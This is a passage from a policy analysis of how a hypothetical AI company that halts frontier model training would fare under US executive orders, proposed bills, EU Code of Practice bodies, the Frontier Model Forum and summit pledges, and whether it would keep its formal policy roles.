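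The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. The sentence follows a clause about the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold. The law firm Pillsbury reads it to mean that the director decides whether each model meets the threshold, which seems more practical.

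Another law firm, Steptoe, points out that the order doesn't define the term. The firm expects officials to include highly capable general-purpose models with advanced cyber skills and to leave out narrow or routine ones. That is a sensible guess, but training compute is not a criterion and the text mentions only cyber capabilities, so even the best model in the world at biology could be left out.

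A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", with protection for the developer's secrets and intellectual property. The developer can also help choose these partners, who may get the model well before the public does.

The order promises no money in return and rules out a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue to be included.

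If the NSA director designated Company A's model in late 2026, the designation would probably remain in place after the company halted training. A model qualifies by reaching a level of ability, so a rival's better model wouldn't disqualify Company A's, and the order has no procedure for removing a model. But officials have to maintain the tests, and they may well raise the threshold as ordinary models get better at hacking. Company A might not learn of the change, since the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

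Keeping the designation would do little for Company A, because the framework covers models that developers haven't yet released. Under halt 1 the company could perhaps submit a fine-tuned upgrade as a model "under development", but under halt 2 it would have nothing to submit. It might still benefit from its existing model, because the order is meant to give public bodies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Company A could keep supplying these organizations as long as its model was on sale, although they would presumably prefer a newer one.

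A newcomer that abandons its first training run, as in halt 4, might have had a covered model for a while. At 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the run would be below California's threshold, but the NSA's test could still cover the unfinished model if it was already good enough at hacking.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

Some leading developers had already agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, access to their frontier models before release. The Trump administration announced these voluntary agreements on 5 May 2026, according to the consultancy EY. An unsigned guide, the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, the last two made when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. It dates the other three to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with an announcement in May 2026,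 so the list is useful as a lead but not reliable.

The tests cover cybersecurity, the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a few other capabilities with both civilian and military uses. CAISI can't legally require them. A company has this status because it and CAISI both agreed to it, so halting training wouldn't automatically end it, though either side could presumably lose interest.

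The agreements also provide for tests after deployment, which would give Company A a reason to stay in touch with CAISI under halts 1 and 2. For example, CAISI might want to retest the old model if users found a new way around its safeguards, though it would probably give newer models priority.

Developers have had less choice in practice than the documents suggest. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the campaign group ARI, says that in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. It calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Officials can't put this kind of pressure on a company that has stopped training, because it has no launch to delay.

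Audits are different because they can cover a company's practices between launches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Company A, a month from its release, would be an obvious candidate for an audit. If the audits continued yearly and covered matters such as the security of model weights, there would be good reason to audit Company A in 2028 as well.

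### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain, FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

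The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and an organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". At first, labs would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

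Industry would provide most of the money, and Hassabis expects the body to need a lot for expert staff and the compute to run large tests. He wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He neither reserves seats for Frontier Labs nor excludes them. The labs would have more say over the tests, because the body would consult them in developing its first evaluations. Later it would write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to do well on them.

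The definition requires an organisation to have a frontier model, so a lab could stop training and still qualify. Company A may struggle to keep qualifying, however, because the body would regularly update the benchmarks to keep pace with AI. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations quarterly at first and replacing any that have become outdated or too easy.

Suppose Company A's model scores 80% on the main test in January 2027, when the threshold is 70%, and the body raises the threshold by five points every quarter. The company halts training in July, when the threshold reaches 80% and its model just qualifies. In October the threshold rises to 85%, and the model fails. Company A would have been a Frontier Lab for nine months, including three after the halt. If the threshold rose more slowly, the company would keep the status longer, but once it lost the status, it could not regain it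 without improving its model.

There is a decent case for letting old models lose frontier status. In cybersecurity, a given level of hacking ability becomes less dangerous once defenders have used better models to find and patch the same flaws. The case is weaker for biology, because vaccines and hospitals improve more slowly. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2027 could probably still help in 2029, so a good standards body would keep a fixed threshold for that risk alongside the moving ones. Hassabis's plan allows this because the body would choose the thresholds.

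His essay also says the body might coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. If all of them stopped together, their models would stop improving and the body would have little reason to raise the thresholds, so Company A could remain a Frontier Lab for years. A company that halted alone, even for the same reasons, could lose that status as other labs' models improved and the body raised the thresholds.

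Hassabis's essay has no procedure for leaving the frontier category. This is odd because the proposal is modelled on brokerage regulation, and a brokerage firm that closes can withdraw its registration. Hassabis probably didn't think anyone would want to leave. He expects the label to carry "significant prestige" and wants it open to any organisation that builds a good enough model.

Several technology executives quickly supported the idea, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis told the news site Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported within three days of the essay that the White House was reviewing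 a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

### Amodei's preference for a federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a stronger regulator a month earlier. His June proposal, as Coin Insider summarises it, would require every model above a compute threshold to undergo outside audits covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, and wrote that the authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

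Amodei and Hassabis agree that the rules should cover only a small class of powerful models, but they disagree about who should make the final decision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei prefers a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, whereas Hassabis would start with an industry-funded body and voluntary tests.

The two proposals also treat a company that halts training differently. Amodei's compute test is fixed, so Company A's model would stay above the threshold unless someone raised the threshold past 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The power to reverse a release could apply for as long as the model was on sale. Similarly, the FAA still issues safety directives for aircraft that went out of production long ago. For a model that many people still use, Amodei's approach makes more sense than Hassabis's, which would stop covering the model because newer ones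 were better.

Anthropic has since circulated a draft federal bill that seems to fall well short of this. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft, which leaked in October, is much weaker than the leading House bill and arguably makes it harder than it is today to legally stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's essay is therefore a poor guide to the definitions Anthropic would now accept in law.

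### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had been discussing one before Amodei publicly called on AI companies in September 2026 to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

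The AI safety group planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its founders hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first described the plan in detail. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays much of that report in Chinese.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. By this account, the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

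The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add to its work. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers are still unspecified.

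The authority's membership rules are also undecided. It would set the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Its planners don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but could include them later if their models reached the threshold. Meta already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which admits companies partly for their capacity to build frontier models, so the new authority's test may be narrower.

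Deciding which models need assessment is separate from deciding which companies belong. If membership depends on having a model that needs assessment, Company A will lose its membership when its model falls below the benchmark, or perhaps sooner, when it has no release to assess. If the founders instead create a standing membership with fees and votes, a company could remain a member after it stops training. Incident reports give some reason to prefer standing membership, because an old model can still cause an accident.

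李 reports a worry within the industry that the authority could become a barrier to entry, with open-source developers in particular unable to help write the standards. A company that stops training could also be excluded from writing them. The three founders will write the first rules, which are unlikely to expel a founder that pauses training. Company A isn't a founder, so it can't count on the same treatment.

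### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals for a federal frontier AI law as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main features | Company A after halt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (revised version) | The least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards | Coverage depends on how the law measures a developer's size |
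| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A licence for each advanced model, with approval required before release | No licence to apply for, unless an upgrade needs one |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Little new work for evaluators to examine, but liability while customers use the model |

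Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill numbered H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. Its requirements for risk frameworks, audits and incident reports would vary with the size of the developer, according to a summary from the sponsors used in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

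If the final law measured size by annual revenue, as California and New York do for large frontier developers, Company A would drop to a lower tier as its sales fell. If the law used total spending on training, as New York's original act did, the company would stay in the higher tier. If it counted only current training spending, the company would leave that tier almost at once. Franklin described the targets as a handful of companies "developing" advanced models, which suggests present activity, but a press statement is weak evidence of what a statutory definition covers.

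Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need a licence to release a model. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Company A released its model in January 2027, so it would need a licence for that model only if the law made developers apply for models already on sale. Otherwise it would need one only for upgrades that the regulator treated as new models, and under halt 2 it might never need one.

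The SAFE AI Act draft would affect a halted company for longer, because a company can be liable for what a model does without releasing a new one. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but Company A would already meet any such limit. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the day Company A halts, they would start on 1 January 2029. Government evaluators would therefore arrive after Company A had gone 18 months without training a new frontier model.

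All three proposals would give the government the power to block dangerous models, which matters to Company A only if that power extends to models customers are already using. It should extend to them, because an official who discovers in 2028 that an old model can help with a serious attack will have the same reason to stop it as to stop a new one.

None of the three plans would override stronger state laws. Even if Congress adopted a definition that excluded companies that had halted training, Company A would remain a frontier developer in California unless the state used its yearly review to bring its own definition closer to the federal one.

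Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could rewrite the definitions.

### Regular reports and an exit rule

The federal government earlier tried to track frontier developers through reports. The 2023 executive order, published in the Federal Register, required companies developing or intending to develop the largest models to give the government information "on an ongoing basis". They had to report current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this requirement, but it hadn't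 completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Regular reporting makes it easy to write an explicit exit rule. For example, a regulator could require any company that had reported a large training run to confirm every quarter that it had no other run under way or planned, and remove the company from the register after eight consecutive confirmations. Company A's first full quarter without training would be July to September 2027, so its eighth confirmation would cover the quarter ending on 30 June 2029, and its status would end two years after the halt.

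Such a rule would suit both a company that had stopped for good and one that was unsure. If Company A changed its mind in 2028 and planned a new run, it couldn't truthfully make the next confirmation, and the count would start again. The regulator would learn of the plan before the run began, whereas under a test at release it might not find out until the model was almost ready.

As with a time limit in California's law, the drafters would have to decide whether fine-tuning counted as training. They might also want the exit to end only the duties about training, since customers could still be using the old model.

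## What formal role each status brings

The label "frontier developer" brings a company many duties but little power. Of the schemes now operating, only the Frontier Model Forum, a private body, gives frontier companies a seat where decisions are made. The EU has given model providers closer access to the people who write its rules than most others get. A company gets that access by selling a model in Europe or by signing a document, whether or not it is still training. Company A would therefore keep most of its formal roles for years after its halt.

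### Duties, channels and seats

A formal role is one that a written rule or list gives to a class of companies. That leaves out any influence a company has because ministers know its chief executive or want its data centres. What remains is easier to judge if duties, channels and seats have separate names:

- A duty is something the company owes a regulator, such as an incident report. The law or the regulator chooses the subject.
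- A channel lets the company tell officials what it knows or thinks. The company chooses what to say, and officials choose what to do about it.
- A seat gives the company a share in the decision, through a vote or a hand in writing the text.

A duty can also inform a government. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. A provider's answers might well change how officials see a risk. But the AI Office chose the questions, and a provider can hardly use its reply to argue for a different definition of systemic risk.

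| Status | Duties to a regulator | Channels | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer in California | Incident reports, and more for large developers | Comments on the definitions, open to anyone | None |
| Provider in the EU | Documentation, and risk management for the most capable models | Workshops during the drafting of the Code of Practice, and a taskforce for signatories | None |
| Member of the Frontier Model Forum | None | Information-sharing with other members | Operating board |
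| Seoul signatory | None that anyone can enforce | None in writing | None |

The planned American standards bodies may add real seats, but nobody has settled their membership rules.

### California's reports and its comment form

SB 53 requires companies to send the state incident reports and, if they are large developers, summaries of risk from internal use. The California Department of Technology directs companies to submit both to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The state would struggle to get this information elsewhere, but the act sets what the reports cover.

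Frontier developers can give input during the yearly review of the act's definitions, when the department must take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. They come under "industry", along with every other company, and have no form or meeting of their own.

The department tells people to leave confidential and proprietary information out of the form. A frontier developer therefore can't use it to describe unpublished training plans, which removes much of the advantage it might have had. The department must consider how hard it is to tell before a training run whether the law will apply, and a frontier developer can still write about that from experience. Company A will still have that experience after its halt, and it will have a better reason than most to ask how the definitions should apply to companies that stop.

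Frontier status therefore gives a company no extra right to comment. Company A could keep commenting for as long as the department invites comments. Its duty to report incidents would last as long as it was a frontier developer, and its summaries of internal risk would stop after 2029.

### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

Model providers had a larger part in writing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate such codes. The Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part in the drafting, while civil society, academics, other companies and independent experts may "support the process". The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) followed this distinction and gave the two groups different levels of access.

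Everyone the Office accepted could join the Plenary, an online assembly of nearly 1,000 participants. Its four working groups covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, systemic risk mitigation, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen unpaid independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the Code. Participants could comment at the meetings or send written comments within two weeks. Providers could do all this and also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round.

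The European Commission's March 2025 page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the drafting timetable. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024. The working groups met in the week of 13 January 2025, and the workshops for providers took place a week later. The round ended with a plenary on 27 January, and the third draft came out on 11 March.

These workshops gave providers a very good channel for input, but no vote. The chairs decided what to write, and the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether the result was adequate. At the closing plenary, providers could say whether they expected to use the Code. This wasn't a vote either, but the drafters knew that a voluntary code would be worth little if no large provider signed it.

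To join the workshops, a provider had to show that it operated in the EU or planned to. Supplying a general-purpose model to the European market was enough. The Office set no minimum for training compute beyond the ordinary definition of such a model, and it didn't ask whether the company was training another one. Every organisation also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public register of lobbyists.

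Company A would meet this test under halts 1 and 2 as long as it sold its model in Europe. Under halt 3 it would have withdrawn the model, and would have to persuade the Office that some other activity counted as "similar". It could also send its scientists as independent experts, who needed no presence in Europe, but they would take part as individuals, without access to the provider workshops. A newcomer that abandoned its first model, as in halt 4, would have had very little to show the Office.

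The 2024 call covered only the first Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027, the month in which Company A halts training. If the Office ran another drafting round with the same entry test, Company A could take part in the workshops alongside companies training new models.

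### The complaint about privileged access

Campaigners thought the providers' access was much too good. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, contrasts the providers' regular workshops with the treatment of about 350 other organisations. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft. In ordinary meetings, participants couldn't unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. The Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but the investigators' sources said it hadn't.

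The reported list of workshop invitations included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. But Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. That complaint can be right even though the developers could speak to the chairs directly, since they were few in number.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about the same channels is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which offered providers workshops in addition to their place in the Plenary. A better defence, also found in the call, is that providers are the companies the Code is for. Jimmy Farrell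 of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act didn't oblige the Office to include civil society.

In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described the text as a collaboration among hundreds of participants, developed through three rounds of feedback. This doesn't really answer the campaigners' complaint, which was about who could talk to the chairs rather than who could write to them.

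It is harder to tell whether the workshops changed the Code. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. Their lobbying seems to have succeeded, but the request appeared in papers they had sent to member states, so their influence may not have come through the workshops.

Some companies apparently got more access than the workshops offered. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), published less than two weeks before the final Code, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society complained that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The AI Office's call didn't provide for such access, so it wasn't a formal role, and a company couldn't have claimed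 it on the grounds that it had a model on the European market.

Another complaint concerned the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process, and Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were preparing to take it to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. A company can have such ties whether or not it is training a model.

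The workload was also a barrier. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical demands kept others out. Civil society groups often had only one or two people following the whole process. Company A might also struggle to keep up by 2029, when its revenue is down to $300 million, even if it still had the right to attend.

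An open consultation may have mattered as much to a company in its position. While the chairs were finishing the Code, the AI Office asked for comments on the Commission's separate guidelines, from anyone with relevant expertise. The European AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* set out a preliminary approach that differs from the final version in two useful ways:

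| Question | Consultation | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that suggests a text model is general-purpose | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Can a provider's own upgrade count as a new model with systemic risk? | Yes, presumably if it uses more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No, if it comes from the same large pre-training run |

Under the earlier approach, a big upgrade during halt 1 could have given Company A a new model to classify. It is unclear whether comments led to the change, or whose they were, but commenting did not require having a frontier model.

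### The taskforce of signatories

Companies that signed the Code now have their own standing group, which the AI Office chairs. The group first met on 30 January 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among those that joined (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*).

Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research, and may comment on the AI Office's guidance documents. Werner (2026) explains in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce* that the Office has to call a meeting at least once a year and that members can ask for more. The group has met more often than that, holding its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, less than six months after the first.

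At that meeting, members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses cover cases where a developer might push its models' capabilities further because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Company A wouldn't need such a clause after halting training, but it would have good reason to argue for narrow ones in its competitors' frameworks.

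The taskforce also lets its members comment, but they have no vote on guidance, and their comments don't replace the Office's public consultations. It still gives them more of a role than California's comment form does, because they can ask for a meeting and discuss the Code with the officials who enforce the Act.

Membership seems to depend on having signed the Code, not on any current model. Signatories choose whether to join, and most have. Any provider "or potential future provider" can sign, so a company doesn't need a model on the market. Even a provider that isn't developing a model with systemic risk, and doesn't plan to, can sign the safety and security chapter, which might suit Company A once its old model had left the systemic-risk class.

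The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google and the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was on the list for the provider workshops, so it could give input while the chairs were writing the Code. Because it never signed, it has no claim to a place on the taskforce now.

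A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it is less clear whether the AI Office can remove one against its will. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a February newsletter, counted 29 signatories, seven more than the Commission now lists, even with xAI included. The difference appears to have no public explanation. Some companies may have withdrawn, or the two lists may count signatures differently.

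Signing also lightens a company's duties, since the AI Office says that providers outside the Code may face more requests for information. When the Office updates the Code, it will share the new text with the signatories and invite them to sign again. If Company A signed in January 2027, it would receive any update from the first review, whether the Office finished the review before or after the halt.

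The EU's AI Act Advisory Forum also has seats for businesses, and the company that now leads the business side isn't a frontier developer. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, but its members have no vote on the rules themselves. It elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The co-chair for commercial members comes from Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics, and the co-chair for non-commercial members comes from the rights group CDT Europe. At the same meeting, the AI Office briefed members on enforcement, recent incidents and the automation of AI research.

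Under the published terms, Company A would keep its place on the taskforce until it withdrew its signature. It would also keep its claim to a place at any future provider workshops as long as it sold its model in Europe.

### The Frontier Model Forum's board and shared information

Unlike California and the EU, the Frontier Model Forum ties a board seat to frontier status. Representatives of the member companies make up its operating board, which oversees the Forum and its executive director. A seat would let Company A help steer the Forum's research and its work on best practices. But the board runs a private organisation and can't make rules for anyone outside it.

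Members also have the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three kinds of information, and a halt would affect them differently:

| What members share | Examples | What Company A could contribute after its halt |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | New jailbreaks, as long as customers use its model |
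| Threats | People trying to steal or tamper with models, and their methods | Attempts on its weights, as long as it keeps them |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Late discoveries about its old model |

Company A would gradually receive more information than it shared, particularly about dangerous capabilities, which developers mostly find in new models. Under halt 3 it would have no customers, so it would have few new jailbreaks to report, but its model weights would still be worth stealing.

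The agreement mainly covers information sharing between companies. The Forum also has a mandate to share information with governments and civil society, but only the member firms signed the agreement, and the Forum describes wider collaboration as a goal. A member can warn a government about a threat without going through the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum has a policy of not lobbying, although American tax law allows a business association of its kind to lobby. Its work can still influence policy, because one of its three mandates is to identify best practices and support the development of standards, and legislators and regulators borrow from such work. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't name the Forum or define a consensus,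 but a practice that all six of the Forum's members have accepted could reasonably count as one.

Suppose the Forum's new scale for rating jailbreaks becomes the usual one. In 2028, Company A, still a large frontier developer in California, might have to explain how its framework takes account of the scale. As a Forum member, it could have helped write the scale. xAI, which isn't a member, would have to give the same explanation about a scale its competitors wrote. The effect is modest, because the act requires only a description, and a developer could presumably say it prefers another method.

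The same thing can happen in Europe. The AI Office said in its consultation on the guidelines that the Code would align with emerging industry best practices. The Forum also has a direct channel to legislators, whatever it calls the arrangement. Its executive director, Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on information-sharing.

Company A would keep its board seat and access to shared information for as long as it remained a member. Its minimum commitment suggests it would remain one until at least January 2030, though no published rule guarantees this.

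### Summit invitations

The Seoul commitments consist of the companies' promises. In return, the governments gave signatories no written guarantee of a vote, a right to comment on future commitments or a place at later summits, although Reid Hoffman of Inflection evidently expected to take part in the next one. No public document appears to have made signing a condition for attending a session.

Signatories did agree to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. This could become a useful channel for a company that officials listen to. As written, though, it is a commitment by the company to the government, and it would lapse with the other commitments once newer models overtook Company A's.

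Later pledges give some idea of whether being on the Seoul list helps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026. The call is President Macron's initiative and includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles in early December.

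All of these companies are on the Seoul list, but they are also large or well known enough that the hosts would probably have invited them anyway. The talks on the Dumfries House Principles began after King Charles invited people to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on UK-US relations, drafted the text. Nvidia's signature is mildly encouraging for a company that has stopped training, since Nvidia has said it isn't developing frontier models either. But unlike Company A, Nvidia is the main supplier of the chips that everyone else trains on.

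This kind of invitation gives a company a channel of communication and sometimes a chance to influence the wording of a pledge, but the host decides whom to invite next time. Company A would stay on the Seoul list indefinitely. That listing gives it no right to attend any summit, before or after its halt.

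## The argument that a halt costs a developer its policy role

Company A would keep most of its formal roles for years after its halt. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that a developer gives up its say in policy when it stops training. Set out as premises, their argument would be:

1. A developer that halts falls outside the definitions of a frontier developer.
2. Those definitions decide which companies hold formal roles.
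3. Formal roles are a large part of how developers influence policy.

If all of this were true, a developer that halted would lose much of its influence. The argument is weak as it stands, mainly because the legal definitions still cover companies that halt, and give them few policy roles anyway. A version based on what a company knows and can offer is much stronger, and closer to what people in the industry have said.

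### Who has argued something like this

Company leaders usually argue that to affect how AI develops, a company has to work on the models that matter. Anthropic applied this argument to research in *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 statement of strategy. It argued that some of the worst safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need to study such models.

Anthropic relied on a related argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors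 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen, and that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing even where its written commitments don't require it.

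Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes closer to an argument about influence. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's safety practices spread because its rivals compete with it for staff, customers and good press. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

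So even on Amodei's account, falling behind weakens a company's influence without ending it. But a company that has stopped training is worse off than one in third place, because it competes for fewer of the same recruits and customers.

Other companies' leaders have mostly said that slowing down alone wouldn't work. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November 2026 for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

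None of these arguments depends on a legal definition, and it would be unfair to say they include the claim that the law stops covering a company that halts training. Listeners more likely add that claim themselves when they hear that a company must stay at the frontier to matter.

### Whether a halted company leaves the definitions

Whether Company A keeps its status after halting training depends on how that status is defined. It keeps any status based on a past act, as in California and New York, or on a signature it hasn't withdrawn. It normally keeps its EU status while its model is on sale. It can lose a status based on its model's rank, as under the Frontier Model Forum's and Seoul definitions, and it gets little from one that depends on submitting new models, as under the federal order of June 2026.

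The claim that halting training takes a company outside the definitions of a frontier developer is therefore false for the laws now in force and partly true for voluntary schemes. It may become more accurate if the planned American standards bodies raise their thresholds as models improve.

### Whether the definitions give companies their influence

A company that stops meeting a definition of "frontier developer" loses a policy role only if that definition gave it one, and most definitions impose duties instead. Company A could remain a frontier developer in California until 2040 without gaining any influence from that status. The Forum does give its members a board seat, but it admits companies for their expertise, resources and safety record rather than their model's rank, so Company A could keep its seat for years after it stopped counting as a frontier developer.

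Much of developers' access in Washington has come by invitation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. No published definition appears to have determined which companies took part. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that had halted training would have been out of place at a meeting about pressing ahead, though it might also have been the only one there with a reason to object.

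It is unclear how much the invited companies gained. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight in September. That may have suited companies that wanted to avoid binding rules, but Amodei was asking for such rules and had gained little from his access.

### The cryptography findings

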